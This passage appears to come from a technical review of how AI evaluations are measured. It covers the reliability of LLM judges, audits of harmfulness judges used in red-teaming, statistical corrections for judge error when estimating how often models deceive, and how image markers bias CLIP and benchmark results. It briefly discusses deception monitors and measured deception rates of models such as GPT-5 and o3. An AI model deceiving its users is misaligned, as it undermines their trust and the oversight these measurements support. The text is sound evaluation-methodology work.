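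*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar gap between consistency and accuracy in pointwise scores. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human ratings. Their scores were also too high, by 23 and 10 points on average. This was an extreme case, with weak judges and answers from a tiny model.

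A judge's overall verdict may not follow from its own scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges compare answers from the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. They fitted equations to predict the verdict from the five scores, but on average these left about 55% of the variance in verdicts unexplained. The figure ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without extended reasoning.

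Some of this variance may be legitimate. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question's subject, and a single equation cannot capture weights that change from question to question. The scores on different criteria were also often nearly interchangeable, with rank correlations above 0.93, which is more worrying for safety measurement. A "safety" score that rises and falls with "style" may reflect little more than the judge's general impression of an answer.

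### Harmfulness judges in red-teaming

Scores on general benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a judge recognises harmful content, especially in red-teaming, where researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 audit, tested judges against 6,642 human-verified labels on outputs from two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. Red-teaming outputs can differ from those used to validate a judge in how the researcher elicited them, which model wrote them and what topic they cover. The audit found that the judges' accuracy varied with all three and was often close to chance.

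For one test, the auditors selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On replies to direct requests, the judge from HarmBench (a public red-teaming benchmark) was right about 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma. Another judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's outputs, depending on the elicitation method, so choosing a better threshold would not have helped much.

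How the auditors chose outputs for labelling limits what these figures show. People labelled only outputs that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. If half the sample is harmful, StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% however good it was, and any judge that usually agrees with it would score close to 50%.

The selection also removed most of the easy cases. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs. It correctly recognises 700 as refusals and guesses on the other 300, of which half are harmful. It will be right about 85% of the time overall, but only about 50% of the time on the 300 hard cases. The same judge could therefore have both the high agreement found in earlier validation studies and the near-chance accuracy found in the audit.

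This makes it hard to say how much of the poor performance comes from unfamiliar outputs. Replies to direct requests, which involve no special technique, were among the hardest of Llama's outputs to judge. If unusual elicitation were the main cause, these replies should have been among the easiest. Differences between models and topics may still be real. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges spotted unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance less well than explicit harms such as violence. But it had no human labels and relied on the judges' consistency with themselves and one another.

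The audit is more informative about false alarms. These can greatly inflate a measured attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which a red-teaming method gets a harmful reply. Researchers commonly count a request as a success if the judge flags any one of many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies to the same request.

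To correct for this, the auditors multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. For example, a measured success rate of 80% with a precision of 40% becomes 32%, while a rate of 60% with a precision of 70% becomes 42%. In one of the audit's comparisons, the method with the highest measured rate ranked last after correction.

The correction removes false alarms but does not add back harmful outputs that the judge missed. The corrected figure is an estimate of how often an output was both flagged and harmful, so the true rate of harmful outputs could be higher. Because the auditors did not label unflagged outputs, their data cannot show how much higher. (Estimators that use both sensitivity and specificity can correct for both kinds of error, but they need labels on unflagged items too.)

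Judges performed better in two other studies that did not restrict labelling to flagged outputs. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge caught 95–100% of the unsafe cases, depending on the label, but its precision was only 50–69%. False alarms were the main problem here too, although the study tested agents with memory rather than red-teamed chatbots.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) is closer to the audit's setting. Two raters labelled 240 outputs, chosen to include many on which automatic judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the final human label on 103 of the 132 clear cases (78%), and the safety classifier Llama Guard matched it on 102. Both results are well above chance, but the comparison excluded the other 108 outputs, which a judge in actual use would also have to label. The raters considered these ambiguous, and many were cases of partial compliance.

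Combining judges may not help much. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of several judges' scores did not clearly correlate with human ratings, and on some harmful requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. When every other judge had mislabelled an output, the remaining judge was much less accurate than usual. The three judges in Petri 2.0 could also share errors.

The auditors suggest collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first, which helps if the judge's errors vary from one output to the next. They also offer a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that judges handled best. Average accuracy on these was 70%, while the paper gives both 53% and 57% for the full set. The 70% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the auditors chose these requests for the judges' high accuracy on them. The smaller benchmark also measures something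 narrower, since a model could do well on it while producing harms that judges have trouble recognising.

### When people disagree

All these accuracy figures depend on the human label being correct, but people often disagree about what is harmful, deceptive or even relevant. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when users dispute their claims. Llama 3.3 70B, the study's judge, had a kappa of 0.52 with an expert annotator when classifying what happened to the disputed claim. Two expert annotators had a kappa of only 0.54 with each other, so the categories were evidently hard to apply, and the judge agreed with an expert almost as well as a second expert did. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, the corresponding figures were 0.71 for the judge and 0.76 for pairs of people.

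Comparing a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is useful, but similar kappas can result from different kinds of error. Two people's disagreements might roughly cancel out, so that both report about the same rate of harmful replies. A judge with the same kappa might consistently label more replies harmful than people do, and so report a much higher rate. A researcher measuring a rate therefore needs to know the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

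A judge can agree with individual people more closely than those people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges' scores for how unsafe a model's reasoning was had an average correlation of 0.80 with individual people's scores, compared with 0.74 between people. This is possible because each person's score contains individual quirks, and a judge's score may be closer to the group's shared view. If the quirks are independent and equally large, a judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would have a correlation of √0.74, or about 0.86, with each person, so these judges still had room for improvement.

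Researchers sometimes attribute disagreement between a judge and human annotators to borderline cases, which can be checked by giving partial credit for near misses. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and human annotators. Partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", raised it only to 0.67. This small rise suggests that most of the disagreement had another source, although *IndicSafe* interprets it as a sign that many of the differences were borderline.

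Some items may have no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when people must choose one answer but could reasonably give more than one. Suppose 30 of 100 comments could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic. Judge A understands every comment as people do, but answers "toxic" on those 30, where people choose "not toxic", so it agrees with them on 70 comments. Judge B misreads ten of the clear comments but labels the unclear ones as people do, so it agrees on 90. A researcher using raw agreement would pick judge B, even though it is the only one that misreads any comments. Kappa would not solve this, because it also treats the forced choice as the only right answer.

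Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They compared this approach with standard validation on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as judges. Standard validation sometimes picked a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method picked.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), used simulated raters to study how many labels each item needs. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or block an output differed from that of the whole population of raters about 30% of the time. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. When a yes-or-no question also offered "maybe" for cases where both answers were reasonable, one rating per item was about as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings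 without that option.

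## Correcting judge scores with a human-labelled sample

A researcher who has human labels for a sample of transcripts can use the judge's errors on that sample to correct the rate it reports for the rest. The harmfulness audit removed the judge's false alarms but could not add back what the judge had missed. A short formula corrects for both kinds of error. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

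### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let θ be the true share of deceptive transcripts, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The judge flags a share q₁ of the deceptive transcripts and a share 1 − q₀ of the honest ones, so the share it flags overall is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

The researcher observes p and wants θ. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ, and solving for θ gives the correction:

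θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 14% of transcripts. The corrected rate is 0.09 / 0.85, or 10.6%. Out of 1,000 transcripts, about 106 are deceptive. The judge correctly flags 95 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 894 honest ones, for a total of 140 flags.

The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain value and too low when it is above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this value, at which the two kinds of error cancel, is (1 − q₀) / (2 − q₀ − q₁), or one third for this judge. Most misbehaviour that safety researchers measure is rare, so their raw rates will usually be too high.

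The formula can also give a negative rate. If the same judge flagged 4% of another set of transcripts, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, because a judge with a 5% false-positive rate should flag about 5% of transcripts even if all of them were honest. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at zero. A clearly negative result suggests that the specificity measured on the labelled sample does not hold for the new transcripts.

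If the researcher switches to a new judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.90, the new judge flags 18.47% of the same transcripts. With the new judge's own error rates, the correction again gives 10.6%. But a researcher who kept the old error rates would calculate (0.1847 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 15.8%, and might report that deception had risen by half even though the target model had not changed.

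The human labels can still be used after such a switch. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the researcher can run the new judge on the transcripts people have already labelled and recalculate its error rates. Noticing that the judge has changed is harder, and an anchor set is meant to help with this.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's mean over all items and adds the mean difference between the human label and the judge's label on the labelled items:

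θ = (judge's mean, all items) + (mean of human label − judge's label, labelled items)

A deceptive transcript counts as 1 and an honest one as 0. If people label 500 randomly chosen transcripts and find 53 deceptive, while the judge flags 70 of the same 500, the mean difference is (53 − 70) / 500, or −3.4 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's overall rate of 14% gives a corrected rate of 10.6%. The same formula works for average scores on a 1-to-10 scale, if people and the judge both use it.

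A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

θ = (human mean, labelled items) + λ × (judge's mean, all items − judge's mean, labelled items)

Suppose the judge flags 16% of the labelled sample but 14% of all transcripts. The sample probably contains too many deceptive transcripts, so the deception rate from its human labels is probably too high, and PPI++ lowers that rate by λ times 2 percentage points. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For the first judge in the example, λ is about 0.67, so the adjustment is 1.3 points. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge.

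Both versions assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items the researcher wants to measure. Suppose the researcher instead uses an old validation set in which half the transcripts are deceptive. The judge flags 47.5% of that set, 2.5 points too few, so ordinary prediction-powered inference adds 2.5 points to the 14% and returns 16.5%. Rogan–Gladen still returns 10.6%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common deception is. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

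Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled items as on the others. Validation sets often violate this assumption. If the deceptive transcripts in the set are all blatant lies, the judge's sensitivity may be 0.90 on those but 0.60 on ordinary transcripts. The true rate would then be 16.4%, and the corrected estimate of 10.6% would be further from it than the raw 14%.

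Both methods also treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the human labellers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, so the corrected rate estimates the rate those labellers would have found if they had labelled all the transcripts.

### Which interval is narrower

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) compares the methods. It proves that, when the items to label are chosen at random and samples are large, prediction-powered inference gives a narrower confidence interval than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ gives an even narrower interval, and for yes-or-no labels no standard method can give a narrower one in large samples. In simulations with 2,000 items, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference.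 When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

They then tried the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the votes (41 to 49) served as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27–30 points wide for PPI++, 35–44 for ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76–96 for Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be useful.

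But the standard formula gives an interval about 24–26 points wide from those 41 to 49 votes alone, so none of the methods did better than ignoring the judge. These judges predicted users' votes poorly. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1 and a perfect judge would give 2. A judge could help much more if it were scoring something more clear-cut.

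### How many labels to collect

The table gives the approximate number of randomly chosen transcripts that need human labels for a 95% interval of ±3 or ±2 percentage points around the true rate of 10.6%. These numbers come from the variance formulas in the two papers and apply when the judge has scored a very large number of transcripts.

| Method | First judge, ±3 | First judge, ±2 | New judge, ±3 | New judge, ±2 |
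|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 400 | 910 | 400 | 910 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 310 | 690 | 600 | 1,350 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 230 | 520 | 400 | 900 |
| PPI++ | 170 | 390 | 240 | 540 |

The first judge saves a fair amount of labelling, especially with PPI++. The new judge's specificity is only five points lower, but this nearly doubles the number of labels that Rogan–Gladen needs, and the researcher would do better to average the human labels alone. If a construct is contested enough to need three raters per transcript, every figure in the table triples.

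Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, which is the most favourable case. The requirement rises to about 93% at a true rate of 10.6%, and to about 99% at a true rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

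PPI++ has no such cut-off, but it also saves few labels when the behaviour is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the first judge's false alarms would outnumber its correct flags by more than five to one, and a researcher using PPI++ would need only about 13% fewer labels than one working without a judge.

Smaller numbers than these appear in the literature, but only in particular cases. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected rate in that example is zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes about half of it. With the same judge and 200 labels, a flagged share of 50% would give an interval about 21 points wide. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to search engines and needs as few as 100 labelled queries, but one query can involve judgements of several search results.

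With very few labels, correction can make the estimate less accurate. The first judge's raw rate is 3.4 points too high. With fewer than about 60 random labels, the typical random error in the Rogan–Gladen estimate is larger than that, so the raw rate would usually be closer to the truth. More labels cannot make up for too few judged transcripts. If the judge has scored only 1,000, chance variation in the flagged share alone adds about ±2.5 points of uncertainty to the corrected rate.

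The mix of deceptive and honest transcripts also affects how many labels are needed. With the first judge and Rogan–Gladen, reaching ±2 points would take about 1,040 labels if the set had equal numbers of each, compared with 690 if the transcripts were chosen at random. When deception is rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, and only honest transcripts help measure it. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten transcripts of each kind first, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide the mix of the rest.

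### Judges that are close to guessing

The denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which carries the same information because J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

When the true rate rises by one point, the flagged share rises by only J points. To recover the true rate, the researcher has to divide by J, which magnifies any error in the flagged share or in the judge's measured error rates. A one-point error in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.2 points in the corrected rate when J is 0.85, and 5 points when J is 0.2. When J is 0, the judge flags the same share whatever the true rate is, so no correction is possible.

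PPI++ handles a low J better because λ shrinks along with J, so the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels. It is then no more precise than those labels, but it doesn't magnify their errors. Fiedler advises researchers to make a weaker claim when J is low, whichever method they use.

### One labelled sample for two models

Researchers often want to know which of two models misbehaves more. Since Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates, they can halve the labelling by measuring those rates on transcripts from model A and applying them to model B too, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models.

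Suppose both models deceive in 10.6% of transcripts, but model B tends to hedge, which the judge sometimes mistakes for evasion. The judge's specificity is 0.95 on model A and 0.90 on model B. If we correct model B's score with model A's error rates, model B appears to deceive in 15.8% of transcripts. The calculation is the same as for the outdated correction, except that here the judge is unchanged and its error rates differ between models.

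Fiedler derives a general formula for this bias:

bias = [θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀] / J

Here θ is model B's true rate, Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on model B minus those on model A, and J is the judge's value on model A. In the example the bias is 0.894 × 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.3 points. At a true rate of 10.6%, a one-point difference in specificity between the models causes more than eight times as much bias as a one-point difference in sensitivity.

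Fiedler's test on real data used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, because its answer key supplies the true labels. Judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The judges' error rates came from Qwen's answers only.

On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judge, Mistral Large, recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened this gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which made the wrong ranking look well supported.

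When the same judge error rates are used to correct both models' scores, the corrected difference between the models is the raw difference divided by J. If J is positive, this correction can't change which model scores higher. It can only enlarge the gap, even when the gap exists because the judge's error rates actually differ between the models.

Labelling both models' answers removed the confident error but did not give a reliable estimate of the gap between them. Rogan–Gladen gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that excludes the true lead of 4.8. Because the judge was so weak, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and Gemma had probably done unusually well on those.

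The mathematics questions are more worrying because there was little warning. The models were almost equally accurate (a true difference of 0.3 points), and Mistral Large's J differed between them by no more than chance could explain. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a small measured difference in J as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a labelled sample. Checking the difference requires human labels for both models' answers, so sharing saves less labelling.

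### Official advice on automated graders

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary and its adoption as voluntary.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice specifically about judges. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, and the document builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, and keep its logs. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics and lists prediction-powered inference as an option. But it sets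 no minimum number of labels or acceptable error rate. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most measurements of deception or sycophancy fall outside its scope.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed instructions. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute and of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the guide with other researchers. It tells evaluators to have people label transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, to use several raters for subjective qualities such as harmfulness, and to include transcripts the judge did not flag. It also tells them to revalidate the whole set-up whenever the judge model changes, which would prevent the outdated correction.

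Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling from every category of the judge's verdicts, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly recommends a balanced sample from each class. This is a good way to find faults in a rubric, because it supplies enough examples of rare verdicts. But if the labels will also be used to correct a rate, the researcher has to weight each category by its share of all transcripts. Suppose the researcher labels 100 transcripts that the first judge flagged and 100 that it did not. About 68 of the flagged ones and one of the others will be deceptive. Without weighting, sensitivity appears to be 99% and specificity 76%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of −14%. With weighting, the rate is 0.14 × 68% + 0.86 × 1%, or about 10.4%.

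The AI Security Institute has also proposed a statistical model for evaluating the target model and the judge together. In it, each score depends on who graded the item (a person or a judge) and on properties of the item, such as its length or which model wrote it. An evaluator could use it to estimate whether a judge is harsher on one model than on another, a difference that a shared correction ignores.

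### What published error rates make possible

To correct a published rate, a reader needs to know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, or the four counts behind them (correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes), and how the evaluator chose the labelled items. Fiedler also asks for confidence intervals on the error rates and, for comparisons between models, separate figures for each one.

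Some evaluators publish error figures, but often in another form. RAND, a US research organisation, reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automated graders, which gives the size of the errors but not their direction. Anthropic's main figure for Bloom's judge is a rank correlation, and OpenAI's for its factual-error grader is 75% agreement with people. None of these figures is enough to correct a rate, though other developers may disclose more.

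OpenAI's figures for its deception monitor come closest, but they leave the monitor's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic unknown. If its sensitivity on that traffic is 84%, as it was on the labelled set, the 2.1% of GPT-5 responses it flagged corresponds to a true rate of 2.5% if the false-positive rate is zero, 1.3% if it is 1%, and 0.1% if it is 2%.

The comparison with o3, which had a flagged rate of 4.8%, is more reliable. If the monitor's error rates were the same on both models, the true difference was about 3.2 or 3.3 points across that range, compared with a raw difference of 2.7 points. If the false-positive rate was 2% on o3 and 1% on GPT-5, the difference falls to about 2.1 points. Separate labelled samples of ordinary traffic from each model would show which estimate is closer to the true difference.

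## Marks on images and image–text similarity scores

Researchers also take measurements with models that process images, such as CLIP. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input's content. The score for an image i and a caption t is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, u and v:

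s(i, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. OpenAI trained the encoders so that each image scored higher with its own caption than with other images' captions.

To classify an image, a researcher writes a caption for each possible label, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog", and picks the label whose caption has the highest similarity score with the image. This always produces a label, even if no caption fits. The score applies to the whole image, so if a photo contains three dogs, the score does not show which of them a caption describes.

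### Pointing with a red circle

The usual solution was to crop the image to each candidate region and score the crops. In tests by Shtedritski and colleagues, a thin red circle worked better. To find a dog's right ear, their software makes one copy of the photo for each candidate location and draws a circle there. It then scores every copy against the caption "an image of the right ear of a dog" and picks the location a whose marked image iₐ scores highest:

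chosen location = argmaxₐ s(iₐ, t)

They tested this on CUB, a collection of bird photos with named body parts. The software received a list of names and a list of locations and had to pair them. In some runs it also used a matching step (the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm), which relies on each name belonging to exactly one location. Suppose "beak" scores 0.30 at location A and 0.28 at B, while "eye" scores 0.27 at A and 0.26 at B. If each name were placed separately, both would go to A. The matching step in effect compares the totals for the two possible pairings, 0.56 and 0.55, and puts the beak at A and the eye at B.

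| Method | Correct location for a name | Correct name for a location |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Crop | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Crop, with matching | 25.5% | 25.8% |
| Red circle | 46.5% | 29.5% |
| Red circle, with matching | 58.2% | 56.5% |

With the same matching step, drawing a circle identified the right location 58.2% of the time, and cropping did so 25.5% of the time. Shtedritski and colleagues think cropping may do worse because it removes context. For example, a close-up of feathers could come from almost any part of a bird.

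These figures somewhat overstate how well the circle works, because the researchers tried several shapes, colours and sizes on CUB and the style they used scored highest. Without matching, red circles of different sizes averaged 36.4%, ten points below the chosen one. That average is still more than twice the result for cropping, and the chosen circle also beat cropping on all six kinds of animal in a second collection.

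The circle was less useful for finding whole objects from descriptions such as "fourth dog from the right". Here some locations, such as faces, score highly with almost any description. To correct for this, Shtedritski and colleagues subtracted each location's average score over all the descriptions in the test:

chosen location = argmaxₐ [s(iₐ, t) − average of s(iₐ, t′) over all descriptions t′]

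On the RefCOCO test, this method found the right person 58.6% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the cropping method of an earlier system, ReCLIP. For targets other than people, the two methods scored almost the same, at 39.9% and 39.0%. The systems may also have differed in other ways, so the circle may not explain the whole gap. The pattern would make sense if CLIP had learned about circles mainly from news pictures of circled people, although the good results on birds' body parts are harder to explain that way.

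### The circle's effect on the label

News outlets often circle criminals and missing people in photos, and CLIP seems to have learned that association. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP choose among captions in three categories: positive ("honest person"), neutral ("person") and criminal ("thief", "suspicious person"). They used 1,000 computer-generated faces and 1,352 photos of people, each with and without a circle.

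For the version of CLIP that was best at finding body parts, the circle raised the share of criminal labels from 63.9% to 80.9% on the generated faces and from 29.8% to 47.9% on the photos. The share of photos with a positive label fell from 22.7% to 1.6%. The circle also made criminal labels more common on both sets in all four versions whose image encoder is a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). In the fifth version, which has an older type of encoder, the share of criminal labels rose from 43.0% to 46.9% on the photos but fell from 52.9% to 47.7% on the generated faces.

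The absolute rates mean little, because CLIP had to choose one of the captions and classified most of the generated faces as criminal even without a circle. But the changes show that a circle can alter how CLIP classifies what is circled, as well as direct it to that part of the image. A researcher who circled people to measure how threatening they looked would partly be measuring the effect of the circle.

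The circle's own effect on the score matters less when CLIP chooses a location than when it chooses a label. To find "the thief" in a group photo, the software compares copies of the photo with the same circle in different places. If the circle adds the same amount to the "thief" score in every position, the same location still scores highest. To decide whether a circled man is a thief, the software compares different captions for one image, so anything the circle adds to the "thief" score counts directly toward the result.

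The bird results fit this account. Without matching, the circle was much better for choosing a location (46.5%) than for choosing a name (29.5%), whereas cropping was slightly better for choosing a name. The circle is probably not the only cause, because some captions score higher than others on nearly any image. Subtracting each caption's average score over many circled images could help. This would remove any effect of the circle that is the same for every person, but not one that differs from person to person.

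### Which image–text models respond to the circle

To estimate how often CLIP could have seen such marks, Shtedritski and colleagues searched six million images from YFCC15M, a public collection that is part of CLIP's training data. They trained a classifier to rank the images by how likely they were to contain drawn marks, then checked the top 10,000 by hand. They found 70 marked images, about 0.001% of the six million. At that rate, CLIP's 400 million training images would include fewer than 5,000 marked ones. The real number could be higher, because the classifier may have missed some.

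They also repeated the body-part test with other versions of CLIP and with similar models from other developers. These are some of the results for choosing a location on CUB, with matching:

| Model | Parameters in the image encoder | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 87 million | 400 million | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 400 million | 47.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 304 million | 400 million | 58.2% |
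| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 2 billion | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 1.84 billion | 2 billion | 50.4% |
| SLIP ViT-L/16 | 303 million | 15 million | 24.6% |

Only the larger models responded reliably, but size alone was not enough. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 has the same architecture as OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and was trained on five times as many images, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that the people who assembled OpenCLIP's training data favoured attractive pictures and so discarded many marked ones. Someone who replaced OpenAI's model with OpenCLIP's would lose much of the effect.

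CLIP ViT-B/32 was poor at using a circle to find body parts, but adding a circle to photos still raised the share it gave criminal labels from 22.9% to 46.9%. The circle's negative association therefore doesn't depend on how well it works as a pointer, and researchers can't assume that a mark has no other effect on a model just because the model fails to locate things with it.

### How a marker's style affects a benchmark

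Newer vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, and some benchmarks use marks to show which part of the image a question is about. In BLINK, for example, a model may have to decide which of two marked points is closer to the camera. The marks are part of an instrument for measuring the target model's visual perception, so their style should not affect the result.

In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 16 marker styles. The default was a small red circle with a label above it. The alternatives included blue markers, squares, larger markers and labels below the point. The models judged depth and also matched points between two images, such as the same part of two different animals. Changing the marker style could change one model's accuracy on the same questions by as much as 21%.

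Some changes reversed the models' rankings. On the depth questions, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red but lost to it when they were blue. On the matching questions, smaller label text lowered Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by more than ten points and moved it from third place to sixth. On average, marker size and label position mattered more than colour or shape. No style was best for every model, so a benchmark designer can't solve the problem by choosing a single style.

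Some of the changes in rank reflect small changes in score. InternVL3-8B ranked fourth on BLINK's depth questions with the default marker, eighth with square markers, and third with larger label text, when it passed Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published percentages all fit a set of 85 questions. If so, InternVL3-8B got 11 more questions wrong when it fell to eighth, but it rose to third by getting only one more right while Gemini 2.5 Pro got one more wrong.

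Image compression also changed the rankings. JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, though people mostly can't see the difference at quality settings above 70. Feng and colleagues compared four settings and found that the rankings on BLINK's depth questions shifted considerably, while those on MME, a benchmark that relies more on general knowledge, had a single reversal. They think tasks about exact points depend more on fine detail. BLINK's small size may also contribute, since a few changed answers can reorder models with similar scores.

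### Separating the marker from the questions

A benchmark score also depends on which questions are in the test. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from a larger pool and found that the rankings changed from set to set even though the markers stayed the same.

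Feng and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to separate the marker's effect from this chance variation. They drew many new sets of questions at random from the test, each the size of the original. They sampled with replacement, so a set could include some questions several times and omit others. For each set, they calculated the difference in the model's accuracy between the default marker and an alternative. The middle 95% of these differences formed a confidence interval, and they counted the marker's effect as significant if the interval excluded zero.

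Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both accuracies and has little effect on the difference between them. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly with red markers and 660 with blue ones. It gets 60 questions right only with red and 20 right only with blue. The difference is 4 percentage points, and the paired interval runs from about 2.3 to 5.7. If we treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −0.1 to 8.1, and we could not rule out chance.

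Every model had at least one style with a significant effect, but with 16 independent comparisons at the 95% level, a model that no marker affected would have a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The size of the largest swings is better evidence that markers matter.

Feng and colleagues also define a ratio, R, to compare the two sources of variation:

R = (average over markers of Var(Δ)) / Var(accuracy with the default marker)

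Δ is the difference in accuracy between the default marker and an alternative, and both variances are calculated across the bootstrap sets. They interpret an R of 1 or more as a sign that changing the marker affects accuracy at least as much as drawing a new set of questions.

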